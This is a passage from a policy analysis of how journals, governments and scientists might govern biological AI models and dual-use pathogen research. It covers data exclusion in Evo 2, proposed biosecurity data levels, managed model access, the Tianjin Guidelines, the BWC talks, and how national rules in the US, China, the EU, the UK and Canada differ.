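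A venue could require authors to state which organisms they left out and how they filtered the data, and to report tests like those on Evo 2. When the training data are public, as Evo 2's are, reviewers could check the statement fairly easily by searching for the missing viruses. With a private dataset, they would have to trust the authors. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, an article about governing models before their release, points out that outsiders cannot easily evaluate what a model may have gained from proprietary or state-controlled data. Reviewers could test the finished model instead, but the largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion weights, and few volunteer reviewers have the hardware or the time to run it. A more realistic rule would require authors to run a standard test and publish the scores.

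A venue would itself have to choose that test and list the data to exclude. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security praised the precautions of Evo's developers in The New York Times because "they don't get any guidance from anywhere". Pannu, who works at the same centre, said in Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) that, without expert advice on which data are risky, some developers make their best guess and leave out viral data. Even a rough list from a major journal would save each group from inventing its own and make their results easier to compare.

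Among honest researchers, excluding viral data mainly hinders those who study viruses. Evo 2 will be little help to a vaccine group that wants to predict how a human virus might change, or to a plant scientist studying a viral disease of wheat, because the team excluded both human and plant viruses. Researchers who work on bacteria or human genetics are affected much less.

Like other journal rules, this one could come too late to affect a model's release. The team released Evo 2 with a preprint in February 2025, about a year before *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). A published requirement would therefore mainly influence researchers who knew about it before they started training and wanted to be able to publish in *Nature*.

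### Restricting data at the source

When one developer filters a dataset, other developers can still use the original data. In February 2026 a group led by Doni Bloomfield of Fordham University proposed in *Science* that governments control access to some of the data instead, and compared this with the rules that already protect patients' records. Pannu, the senior author, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access, "but we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet".

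News reports said that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues make a narrower claim in their companion paper, which is that more than 100 researchers at the 2025 Asilomar meeting endorsed data controls. Support for the general idea doesn't necessarily extend to these particular rules, which sort data into five biosecurity data levels:

| Level | Kind of data | Access rule |
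|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open to all, with optional monitoring |
| 1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs of who downloads what and limits on volume |
| 2 | Data on how viruses that could cause pandemics in animals cross between species, survive in the environment or escape detection | Users must prove their identity; stronger security and hidden marks that help trace leaks |
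| 3 | Data on how viruses that infect humans spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Users need approval for a particular use and work inside a secure system |
| 4 | Data on altered viruses from families with pandemic potential, where the change makes them spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better | Screening before any access, and the closest monitoring inside a secure system |

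The data levels are named after laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are otherwise unrelated, so level 3 data need not come from a level 3 laboratory.

Suppose a botanist sequences a newly discovered virus that streaks tulip petals. Because tulips are eukaryotes, the virus's sequence belongs at level 1, and other scientists would need managed access to download it. It would not rise to level 2, which concerns viruses from families that could cause pandemics in animals. The tulip's own genome and the genome of a virus that infects only soil bacteria would both stay at level 0. Tulip virus sequences that are already public would stay public, because the scheme covers only newly created data.

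The tulip virus also raises a question about how narrow the scheme is. The *Science* article, as quoted by Newsmax, proposes limiting access to "a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data". Level 1 has fairly light rules, but it covers every new sequence from any plant or animal virus. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative says that how broadly controls should apply is a key open question, since covering human pathogens alone may not be enough. She is more certain that the controls should be tiered.

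Limiting the scheme to new data makes it feasible but leaves a great deal of information about viruses open. Bloomfield and colleagues expect that the most dangerous abilities will depend on data that scientists have yet to produce, especially from experiments that link a change in a virus to a change in its behaviour. Such experiments take money and expertise, so relatively few laboratories would have to comply. But the researchers note that some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will do, and say they would have to revise the scheme if models could learn enough that way. They call the levels hypotheses and want researchers to test them by training models with and without particular datasets.

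For levels 3 and 4, the data would stay in a trusted research environment. Scientists send their code to the data and receive only results that staff or software have checked. OpenSAFELY does this with health records in England, and the United States built a similar system for COVID-19 patient data. Researchers have done useful analysis on both systems without holding the records, but neither has hosted large AI training runs. Bloomfield and colleagues would also forbid anyone to take away the weights of a model trained on highly hazardous data. NeurIPS would have to exempt such work from its sharing rules.

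The proposal is addressed to governments. It calls for the US Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, and suggests that NIH could issue initial rules if Congress is slow. A journal could act sooner by asking authors to state the level of any new dataset and deposit it in a repository with matching controls. Reviewers could check the stated level against the definitions and confirm that the repository restricts access, but they could not tell whether the authors had already emailed the files to colleagues.

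Reviewers would need clearer definitions to do this well. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier US policy for relying on what scientists "reasonably anticipated" from an experiment, because such a vague test can produce inconsistent answers. Yet their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 all begin with data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model something. They expect the board to replace this wording with specific lists of virus families, data types and quantities. Until then, two journals could put the same dataset at different levels.

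Safeguards would delay honest researchers and add to their expenses. NIH committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer a request, and scientists have complained that some decisions look arbitrary and are hard to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want guaranteed deadlines and an independent appeals process. They also concede that secure systems with enough computing power for AI are expensive, and propose that Congress pay to build one and that user fees help run it.

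Fees and identity checks would most burden scientists with little money or few connections. The *Science* article says that governments should make sure biosecurity concerns do not shut out researchers from less wealthy institutions or nations. This is only an aim, and the companion paper's plan for a shared platform is designed around American institutions. A laboratory in a poorer country could contribute virus data to a system it could not afford to use. The H5N1 dispute raised a similar worry about countries that supply influenza viruses.

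Speed matters most during an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia academic, applies the scheme to early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January, and within weeks laboratories around the world were studying how the virus entered human cells. Moderna and BioNTech used such data to choose vaccine candidates before WHO declared a pandemic in March. Much of this research might have fallen under level 3 or 4.

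Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the problem and would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. But according to the post, nobody knew in January 2020 how significant the outbreak would be, so an expert panel would have had to decide before the evidence was clear. A panel could err on the side of openness, but it could not reverse that decision. A workable rule would probably name in advance the events that trigger an exception, so scientists would not have to wait for a committee to meet.

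### Assessing a model before release

A venue could also require authors to examine what their model can do before they decide how to release it. According to Axios, the *Science* group warned that developers often release new biological models "without conducting basic safety assessments" that other life scientists would consider standard. Chan and colleagues cite a count of AI-enabled biological tools in which analysts examined 57 leading tools closely and found that 82.5% had at least one open-source component. The analysts found no correlation between how useful a tool might be for misuse and how easy it was to obtain, so developers of the riskier tools were apparently no more cautious about releasing them. Developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.

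A biosecurity risk assessment can be short enough to include in the paper itself. *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper on a model trained on viral genomes, contains one. The developers report that only 0.2% of the viruses in their training data infect humans and about 1% infect mammals, and that they did not train the model to consider which host a virus infects. They conclude that the biosecurity risk is low.

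Those percentages are easier to check than most impact statements because a reviewer could compare them with the dataset. But they don't show what this model learned, and a model can learn from even a small share of its data. The Evo 2 team tested its model's abilities directly, which provides stronger evidence but takes more work. A venue could accept a count of the training data from most authors and ask for tests when the count showed a substantial amount of material on human or animal viruses.

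As with other dual-use research, the assessment is most useful when it starts early. Before training, a group can still change its data or ask whether a less hazardous dataset would bring the same medical benefit. Evo 2's developers worked with outside biosecurity specialists on the exclusions and tests before releasing anything. A journal could ask for the assessment and its date, and treat an assessment written after the model went online as a failure to comply.

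*The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that evaluators should use the period before a model's release, which it calls the embargo window, to consider what the model might do if it had more data. This is harder than measuring what the model can do now, because evaluators have to estimate abilities that nobody has observed. Two competent teams could reach different answers, and a conference would have little basis for choosing between them.

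If the assessment finds a serious risk, the authors can offer managed access to the model. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* summarises a framework for this that the Nuclear Threat Initiative published in January 2026. The framework sorts tools into four levels of risk. A program that predicts which proteins interact would be at the lowest level, and anyone could use it without a check. A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with experimental data would be at the highest, where users would have to document their project and have their institution oversee it.

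The required check also depends on the type of access. Developers can keep the weights on their own computers and let people send requests through an interface. They can then monitor use, refuse certain requests and close accounts. AlphaFold 3's web server, for example, does not make predictions for certain viral proteins. This arrangement can also widen access, because users don't need expensive hardware.

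*Know your scientist* adapts rules that banks use against money laundering. Research institutions would vouch for their scientists, software would screen the model's output, and the model's host would watch for worrying patterns in each user's requests over time. No single layer has to be reliable. The host could start immediately, without a new law, by changing its terms of service. The weak point is the institution's guarantee. A host in California may have no good way to judge one from a small private laboratory or a university in a rival country, and could find it easier to refuse.

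Reviewers could check some of this by applying for an account and confirming that the weights aren't available elsewhere, but they would have to take the developer's word that anyone reads the logs. The burden on developers is considerable, since they must run a service for years after the research grant has ended. In the NTI framework's case studies, national laboratories, international collaborations and small organisations all struggled to find resources to assess risk or set up controlled access.

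Managed access works well only when users cannot get the same ability elsewhere. If an open model does nearly the same job, a person with bad intentions will use that one, and the checks will mainly inconvenience people who are willing to give their names. Venues therefore have good reason to require managed access only for models that add a dangerous ability to what is already public. Several venues would also need to adopt the requirement together, or authors could submit to one that doesn't have it.

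### Objections from open science

The main scientific objection is that outsiders cannot properly check a model they can't download. Brixi and colleagues gave this as a reason for releasing Evo 2 in full, arguing that openness lets researchers examine, reproduce and build on the work. They also searched inside the model and found features that matched parts of genes and proteins. Other groups can repeat that search because they have the weights, but they could not do so through an interface that only returns answers.

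Supporters of managed access reply that a journal can let approved scientists check a paper's results. This preserves scrutiny of the main claims, since a few independent groups are enough to find an error in them. It does less for researchers who want to use a model in ways its developers never considered, and who may not be able to describe the project well enough to win approval. Developers can reduce this loss by releasing a filtered version to everyone and a fuller one only to users who pass checks. ESM3 has an open version trained without viral sequences, and Brixi and colleagues list the largest ESM3 model as closed.

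Critics can also say that the danger is hypothetical, while the harm to science is certain. Pannu argues in Axios that experts have repeatedly failed to predict what AI will be able to do, and that the worst outcomes are bad enough to justify preparing for them without knowing when they might arrive. This is a reasonable argument for precaution, but the same uncertainty counts against any detailed scheme, because experts who predict AI's abilities badly may also misjudge which datasets will give it dangerous ones. The *Science* paper partly allows for this by recommending that governments reassess the restrictions regularly.

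Some restrictions could leave other parts of science more open. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that controlling the most sensitive data would give developers less reason to withhold their models. They add that a common system of data levels could make biological data more standardised, which would also help honest developers. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* agrees that poorly curated data hold the field back and uses secure, tiered data sharing as a case study. Both benefits are plausible, but they depend on well-run repositories, which need funding. The first also depends on new data being much more useful than the old data, which will stay public.

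Venues are best placed to answer the objection that academics get little credit for restricted releases. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* describes its author's experience on academic promotion committees, where it took years to persuade members to value even open-source software. Journals could state in their instructions that a controlled release satisfies the sharing rule, and give each release its own citable record that promotion committees can count.

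## Which codes of conduct have scientists in rival countries accepted?

Scientists in rival countries have to some extent agreed on what responsible research involves, which would make it easier for journals to require these safeguards of authors from those countries. Science academies in China, Russia and the United States endorsed a set of principles in 2005, and Chinese and American specialists wrote a fuller set together in 2021. Both texts are very general, and neither gives anyone the power to penalise a scientist who ignores it.

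### What a code can do

A code that states ideals might include the principle that biologists should work only for peaceful purposes, but leave them to decide what that means in practice. A teaching code includes examples, so that students can recognise a dangerous experiment and know whom to ask about it. An enforceable code sets duties specific enough that violations can be identified, and some body has the power to investigate and punish them. The rules that followed Asilomar became enforceable when NIH made them a condition of its grants.

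International codes usually start as lists of ideals, so their force depends on what universities, funders and journals do with them afterwards. A university could teach the ideals in a compulsory course, or write them into employment contracts and dismiss a researcher who broke them.

### The academies' statement of 2005

The InterAcademy Panel, a worldwide network of science academies since renamed the InterAcademy Partnership, issued its statement on biosecurity in December 2005, just before a meeting of Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) members. The statement covers awareness, safety and security, education and information, accountability, and oversight. The InterAcademy Panel (2005) offered these as an incomplete list of principles for scientists who might want to write their own codes, so the statement belongs with the codes that state ideals.

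It has the widest support across political divides of any such text. The published list of supporters has 68 names, including two international bodies, the African Academy of Sciences and TWAS, an academy for the developing world. The rest include the academies of India and Pakistan, of Israel and the Palestinians, of China and Taiwan, and of Russia, Cuba and the United States. Iran's academy is not on the list.

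An academy's endorsement commits its leaders, but most working biologists don't belong to an academy and may never have heard of the 2005 statement. In 2022 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told BWC members that there were still "no broadly accepted international norms or guiding principles" for promoting biosecurity in life-science research. The centre was arguing for a newer text that it had helped to write, so it had a reason to overlook the old one. But it could hardly have made this claim if the 2005 principles had become routine in laboratories.

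The treaty's member governments review it roughly every five years. At the 2006 review conference, they supported codes of conduct in general terms, agreeing that codes were important and calling on each other to encourage them.

### How the Tianjin Guidelines were written

China proposed a model code for biologists in 2015, according to Tianjin University, whose scholars drafted the text. China and Pakistan submitted it to the 2016 review conference and another document in 2018. At this stage the code was a proposal from two governments, and scientists elsewhere had no particular reason to regard it as their own.

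In 2021, Tianjin University's biosafety centre, the Johns Hopkins centre and the InterAcademy Partnership rewrote the code as a set of principles. They held two online workshops that spring. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *International Guidelines for Biosecurity Ethics* puts attendance at over 20 people from 15 countries. In *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China*, China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun (2021), referred to discussions among scientists from 21 countries, a figure that may also cover earlier meetings.

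The result was the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists, which has ten principles:

| Principle | What it asks of scientists and institutions |
|---|---|
| 1. Ethical standards | Use biology for peaceful purposes and guard against its misuse |
| 2. Laws and norms | Know and follow national and international rules, and help to improve them |
| 3. Responsible conduct of research | Prevent misconduct, and be aware that research could help someone develop weapons |
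| 4. Respect for research participants | Protect the people and animals studied |
| 5. Research process management | Consider biosecurity at every stage and set up oversight |
| 6. Education and training | Train staff at all levels, with regular teaching on ethics |
| 7. Research findings dissemination | Balance benefit against harm when publishing |
| 8. Public engagement | Explain benefits and risks, and address misunderstandings |
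| 9. Role of institutions | Monitor risks, and keep equipment and facilities from harmful use |
| 10. International cooperation | Share good practice and help respond to biological threats |

*The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists* (China and Pakistan, 2022) do not mention AI, but they can be applied fairly easily to computational work. The third principle calls for measures against the misuse of data and expertise as well as of biological products and equipment. A note defines "scientists" as people whose work includes biological science, and counts those who fund, manage, disseminate or oversee research, so the guidelines cover journal editors as well as authors.

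The principles are too general to settle a hard case. Under the seventh principle, the group with the virus model from the NeurIPS example should balance the benefits of publishing against the harm. After a sincere discussion, the group could release the whole model or keep the weights private, and claim either way to have followed the Guidelines. The Guidelines are ideals, and they recommend that institutions turn them into something more definite. The sixth principle calls for training but does not supply the examples a teacher would need.

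The InterAcademy Partnership endorsed the Guidelines on 7 July 2021. Supporters cite its more than 140 member academies, but the six people who signed the *Certificate of Endorsement* (2021) were members of the partnership's steering committee. In 2005, by contrast, each academy endorsed the statement in its own name.

### Why joint drafting was possible

Relations between the two governments were poor at the time. The South China Morning Post reported that the project launched amid tension over the origins of Covid-19. Several features of the project seem to have helped it survive.

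A US State Department office supported Johns Hopkins's work on the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines. According to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*, the drafters kept in close touch with that department and with the Chinese foreign ministry. American scientists were improving a Chinese text with their own government's help, and neither side had to accept a finished document from the other. Peter McGrath, coordinator of the InterAcademy Partnership, which belonged to neither country, also played a key part in drafting and editing.

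The Guidelines are also narrow in subject, concentrating on deliberate misuse, which China and the United States had both already renounced by joining the BWC. They describe preventing accidental harm as equally important but give it much less space, citing the scope of the treaty. Whatever the motive, this focus meant the drafters did not have to discuss whether a laboratory accident had started the pandemic.

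Finally, accepting the Guidelines required very little. Nobody would inspect a laboratory, and the text only encourages institutions to adopt "elements" of it, adapted to their own circumstances. A Chinese university and an American one could both say they followed it while keeping rules as different as their countries' laws. A stricter text would have been more useful to an editor, but the two sides would probably have found it much harder to agree on.

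There is little public evidence that institutions have changed their rules because of the Guidelines. Their promoters have recorded endorsements, workshops and speeches, which show that the text is well known among biosecurity specialists, but not what happens when a doctoral student in China or the United States proposes a risky experiment.

### Why the treaty's members have not adopted them

China and Pakistan presented the Guidelines to BWC members in September 2021. SIPRI, a peace-research institute in Stockholm, records that many states supported them at that year's expert meetings. In April 2022 China and Pakistan, with Brazil as co-sponsor, asked the coming review conference to endorse the Guidelines. They also asked it to have members exchange information on how the Guidelines were spreading and report back at the following review, now due in 2027. This second request was modest,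 but it would have produced some of the evidence on the Guidelines' use that is now missing.

The treaty's members decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision that more than 180 others support. At the conference in late 2022, the United States argued for endorsing the Guidelines. According to CBW Events, which publishes reports on BWC meetings, endorsement had broad support but was cut from the final document as delegations tried to reach consensus. A proposed database on assistance and any mention of gender were cut too. CBW Events' *The closing of the Review Conference and some reflections* (2023) calls the method "consensus by deletion". Russia was also using the conference to press claims about laboratories in Ukraine, which Ukraine and the United States strongly refuted, according to Arms Control Association's *BWC Review Conference Dispatch*. The failure to endorse the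 Guidelines is therefore weak evidence that governments objected to their content.

The conference set up a working group to find ways of strengthening the treaty. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the group's chair circulated that October, encourages states to promote voluntary codes and ethics education. It also "welcomes" the Tianjin Guidelines as one useful model among others, but doesn't name the others.

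By then the American position had changed. In December 2025 the United States said it could not agree to a paragraph that endorsed only these guidelines. CBW Events' *The opening day of the Seventh Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025) presents this as an example of national politics affecting the talks. The complaint had some substance, since a treaty document that names a single code gives special standing to that code and the country that promotes it. Adding a second code would have met the objection, but in August 2026 the United States proposed deleting the sentence altogether.

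By that stage the draft only "acknowledged" the Guidelines. Iran suggested that the group "take note" of them instead, and China replied that earlier versions had said "endorse" and that it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge" (CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026)). None of these verbs would require a laboratory to do anything. The delegates were arguing about how much credit to give a text named after a Chinese city, although an American university had co-written it with State Department support.

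Delegations disagreed even over the word "voluntary". Western European delegations thought it unnecessary in a sentence that only encouraged states to act, and feared it would weaken the encouragement. Russia wanted a clear line between what was voluntary and what was obligatory. The October draft also proposed an international network that would write free teaching materials on biological security and support exchanges of students and staff. If members agree to the network, it could help working scientists more than the choice of any verb in the text, because the Guidelines need worked examples before anyone can teach from them.

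### Scientific advice for the treaty

The working group has spent more effort on how BWC members get scientific advice. The treaty has no permanent body of scientists to tell them what new research means for the ban. In 2022 the members decided to develop one, and the working group is negotiating its design. The International Science Council's *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) recommends an independent body of recognised experts who can bring in other specialists. Such a body could study biological AI models and suggest what a general duty to "consider biosecurity" should mean for the people who train them.

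By August 2026 delegations had agreed on much of this, including that experts would serve as individuals, not as government representatives. A review group would report to members every year and compile those reports for the review conference held every five years, and temporary working groups could examine particular subjects. The chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, opened that month's session by mentioning recent reports of researchers using AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature.

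The remaining disputes are mostly about control. Delegations disagree over whether parts of the new system should decide by consensus, which might let one government block a line of inquiry it disliked. Delegations also asked what should happen to an expert who hid a conflict of interest, and whether the government that nominated the expert would share the blame.

Several governments want a guarantee that experts will come from all regions. Uganda's delegate told the closing meeting that he would be shocked if others discussed outbreaks affecting his country without representation from Uganda, according to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations. The United States was the only delegation that did not join the agreement on one proposal about geography and gender. The outcome also matters for codes of conduct, because scientists in Africa or South Asia have less reason to accept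 advice from a panel that includes none of them.

The paragraphs on codes and scientific advice also depend on settling older disputes over sanctions and export controls, because members treat the report as a package and no paragraph is final until they have agreed on all of them. Importing countries want to challenge export refusals, while exporting countries want to keep the decision to themselves. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), delegations had agreed at least informally on 93.5% of the text by the end of August. Ambassador Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

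UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the group's tenth session for 7 to 11 December 2026, the last five working days in its mandate. Even if the group succeeds, its report will contain only recommendations for the members to consider, probably in 2027.

### The protein designers' commitments

In March 2024, protein design researchers published a set of values and ten voluntary commitments without waiting for governments to act. These grew out of a meeting on AI safety that the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design held in October 2023. The signatories included the institute's director, David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

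The signatories promise in general terms to avoid research likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse. Some of their other commitments are more concrete. According to the Institute for Protein Design's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*, they must report concerning research practices and buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the industry's screening standards. *Toward Managing AI Bio Risk* adds that they agreed to evaluate the risks of their AI models and to promote research that helps in emergencies such as outbreaks.

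The promise about DNA gives suppliers a chance to stop a dangerous design before anyone builds it. It is also much easier to check than a promise to be careful, because a laboratory's invoices show where it bought its DNA. But it has little effect on a group that only writes software, which buys no DNA and can share its model with people who never signed. It also relies on the suppliers' screening, and the study in *Science* found gaps in that screening.

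The signatories generally support open access to models but accept restrictions when a system poses unresolved risks, according to The Decoder. They leave each developer to judge when a risk counts as unresolved.

UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development* reported that more than 100 senior scientists from more than 20 countries had signed at the launch. Rosetta Commons' *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024), a notice from a network of laboratories that share protein-modelling software, put the total at 154 by 15 March. It passed 170 later that year. Because the signatories lead research teams, each signature could affect a whole laboratory. The number of countries does not show how many of those laboratories are in China or Russia.

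The number of countries is also a poor guide to how much of the field has signed. GeekWire reported that researchers at Google DeepMind, which developed AlphaFold, were not among the early signatories, and that Google pointed to its own AI principles instead. A company that large may influence the norm more than several countries with one signatory each.

These commitments come closer to an enforceable code than the Tianjin Guidelines, since a signatory could clearly break the one about DNA. But they carry no agreed penalty, and a scientist who reports a colleague may risk a valuable working relationship. A follow-up workshop in January 2025 recommended actions for funders and policy specialists as well as scientists (*Responsible Biodesign Workshop*). Unlike the signatories as a group, funders can penalise a laboratory.

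### The Nuclear Threat Initiative's statement

NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, published in 2025, expresses a shared concern, much like some of the appeals from the 2025 Asilomar meeting. Its signatories make no promises about their own research, so nobody could be found in breach of it. They say that AI could make it easier to build a known pathogen and could help someone design one worse than any in nature, perhaps within the next few years if nobody develops adequate safeguards. They also worry about AI agents that plan experiments and operate laboratory equipment, and about designs that evade DNA screening, disease surveillance or medical treatments. They call on governments, companies, academics and others to develop safeguards together.

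Its list of signatories is still useful evidence of who is willing to agree publicly with whom. The list has 43 names, with affiliations but no countries. Counting each person under the country of their listed institution or former government places 35 of them in 12 countries. Eighteen are in the United States and four in China. India, Nigeria and the United Kingdom have two each, and Argentina, Canada, France, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore and South Korea have one each. The other eight work for international bodies, list an organisation that is hard to place, or list none. The count reflects workplaces rather than nationalities, and a few assignments are debatable.

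The four signatories in China include Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, one of the country's best-known computer scientists, and Weiwen Zhang of the Tianjin University centre that helped write the Guidelines. Tom Inglesby of the Johns Hopkins centre also signed, so people from both universities behind the 2021 text were still willing to sign a common position on AI. No signatory lists an affiliation in Russia, Iran or Pakistan. The signatories are also unusually interested in the subject, and many work for organisations that exist to reduce biological risks. NTI notes that signing does not imply endorsement by a person's institution.

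### Whether unmonitored pledges change anything

An obvious criticism is that unchecked promises mostly attract people who would have behaved well anyway. None of these texts provides for inspections, regular reporting or penalties. A laboratory director who already bought DNA from a careful supplier could sign the 2024 commitments without changing anything, while one who preferred a cheaper, careless supplier could decline to sign. The number of signatures therefore doesn't show whether a pledge changed anyone's behaviour. The record of the 2005 statement also supports this criticism, because 68 academies endorsed it but specialists later overlooked it entirely.

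Supporters can reply that a code can be useful without changing its signatories' behaviour, because it gives funders and editors a standard they did not invent. An editor who asks an author about biosecurity can cite a principle that scientists from many countries helped to write, instead of defending a private opinion about risk. The Tianjin Guidelines are suited to this use because they address funders and journals directly.

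How well the reply works depends on the code's wording. If an editor asked the virus-model group whether it had considered biosecurity at every stage, as the Guidelines recommend, the group would almost certainly say yes, and the editor could do little with that answer. If the editor instead asked a laboratory which company made its DNA and whether that company screens orders, a colleague could check the answer in an afternoon. A journal could ask every author that question, including those who never signed a code, and refuse papers from laboratories that would not answer. This would make a voluntary commitment enforceable without a treaty or a new law.

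The advantage of the Tianjin Guidelines is that Chinese scientists are unlikely to see them as an American imposition, because their own government has promoted a code of this kind since 2015. A journal could cite the Guidelines as its reason for asking about DNA and use the 2024 commitments as the model for its question. American researchers might now object that their government no longer supports the Guidelines in Geneva, but its request to delete a sentence from a draft report does not stop journals from using them.

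## How much do national rules differ?

The Tianjin Guidelines leave each country to turn general principles into rules, and the results differ widely. The United States makes most of its rules a condition of federal research funding. China and Canada regulate laboratories regardless of who funds the work. The European Union imposes binding duties on developers of the largest AI models but leaves rules on the misuse of laboratory research mostly to its member states. The United Kingdom relies on pathogen controls and voluntary guidance. Most of these rules do not cover biological AI models that nobody has yet used in a laboratory.

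| | Dual-use laboratory work | Work done only on a computer | Orders for synthetic DNA | AI developers and biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No federal money for seven kinds of result; outside review of borderline projects | Mostly exempt until someone plans to make the organism | Federal grantees must use certified suppliers, in full from October 2027 | No federal duty specific to biology; California requires safety plans from the largest developers |
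| China | Approval or registration for high- and medium-risk biotechnology | Ethics committees for sensitive research, including AI | Buyers of listed equipment and agents must register them; the Biosecurity Law has no clause on screening orders | A voluntary framework covers biological weapons |
| European Union | Safety directives; member states handle most questions of misuse | Export controls can reach technical information | Screening proposed in a biotechnology law | Binding duties for the largest general-purpose models |
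| United Kingdom | Controls on listed pathogens and genetic modification | No dedicated rule | Voluntary guidance since 2024 | Voluntary testing with the government |
| Canada | Licence, with a plan that covers dual use | The pathogen law covers materials, not models | The pathogen law has no clause on screening orders | A proposed AI law lapsed in 2025 |

### Laboratory work

American policy has changed twice since 2024. The government issued its policy on DURC and PEPP on 6 May 2024 and gave institutions a year to prepare. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Donald Trump ordered agencies to replace it. His executive order also suspended federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function" work. Kuiken, an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, reports (2025) that NIH then announced how it would terminate or suspend such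 grants, and that the Department of Agriculture issued its own guidance.

The replacement came in July 2026. Under its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, the United States Government (2026) will not fund research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven results, if the consequences for society could be seriously harmful:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating a mirror organism
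2. disrupting immunity to the agent or the effect of a vaccine
3. helping the agent resist treatment or escape detection
4. making it more stable or easier to spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
7. recreating an agent that is eradicated or extinct

The policy doesn't list specific organisms, so it can cover a harmless-looking bacterium if the experiment could make the bacterium dangerous. Pannu and colleagues had asked for a similar move away from lists in the testing of AI models, even though it would remove a clear boundary.

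Research that "could potentially" lead to one of the seven results is still eligible for funding after extra review. The lead researcher first states in writing whether the project might fall into this category. If it might, a committee of at least five people at the institution helps prepare a risk-benefit analysis. If an agency is interested in funding the project, the researcher and the committee write a fuller assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming prohibited research. A single independent body then advises the agency, normally within 90 days. If a funded project turns out to meet the definition of prohibited research, the researcher must stop and report it within 24 hours.

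The US policy rules out funding for research that poses a "substantial risk" of a bad result and requires review if such a result "could potentially" occur, but two virologists could reasonably disagree about which phrase describes a given experiment. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from ASPR, the US preparedness agency, calls the policy a single, clear standard. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter control of this research, told reporters that the policy could prove either too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall said it was meant to chill all research on infectious disease. Both comments appear in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网) about why scientists dispute the policy.

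Institutions that take federal life-science money must also check their privately funded projects and report risky ones each year. Those that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to do the same, because a wider ban would need a new law. NIH is separately rewriting the laboratory safety rules that grew out of Asilomar. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes extending them to all biological hazards while cutting paperwork for low-risk research.

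China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, regulates biotechnology research by activity, dividing it into high, medium and low risk. Only an organisation legally established in China may do high- or medium-risk work, and it must first obtain approval or register the project. People responsible for research that the state has banned can be barred from working in that area for ten years to life. The main American penalty is the loss of federal life-science funding for up to five years, and a scientist with a wealthy private backer could keep working during that time.

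Canada also regulates researchers regardless of who funds them. Under its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, a laboratory needs a licence to work with most organisms that cause human disease. Research institutions applying for a licence must explain how they will manage risks, including misuse of the results. A Canadian company with no public funding therefore has a duty that a similar American company does not.

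EU directives protect workers from biological agents and require containment for genetically modified microorganisms. These rules aim to prevent accidents, but a well-contained experiment can still produce a dangerous result. Ethics checks for EU research grants include a question about misuse, but national governments decide most other requirements. British law has a similar gap. Laboratories must tell the government if they hold certain dangerous pathogens and must notify the safety regulator about genetic modification. The main research funders ask applicants to consider misuse, but no British law uses the American idea of dual-use research of concern (DURC) as a class of research with its own review.

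### Work done only on a computer

The 2026 American policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if scientists use software to design "novel forms of biological agents", unless it involves what the government calls an entity of concern. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to create or modify the organism. According to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), the White House chose to set up a group to monitor AI in biology instead of banning funding for it.

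The group with the virus model in the NeurIPS example could therefore use a federal grant to predict which mutations help a virus escape antibodies. If it then proposed to build and test one of those variants, it would probably need the independent review, because escape from immunity is on the list of seven results. The government might also refuse to fund the work at all.

The exemption also doesn't apply if the work involves a country, institution or person of concern. Officials will publish lists naming them, but the 2025 order gave China and Iran as examples of countries of concern. Code that would be eligible for American money if a team in Boston wrote it alone could therefore become ineligible if part of the funded work took place in Beijing, even if the code were the same.

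Lynda Stuart's distinction between designing and building supports the general exemption, and many harmless projects would be delayed if every protein model needed federal review. But the exemption is harder to defend because the policy's definition of serious harm includes an "information hazard", meaning knowledge that is dangerous to spread. A model that reliably predicted immune escape could be such a hazard before any laboratory work began, and the organisation that later built the virus might have no American grant that could be withdrawn.

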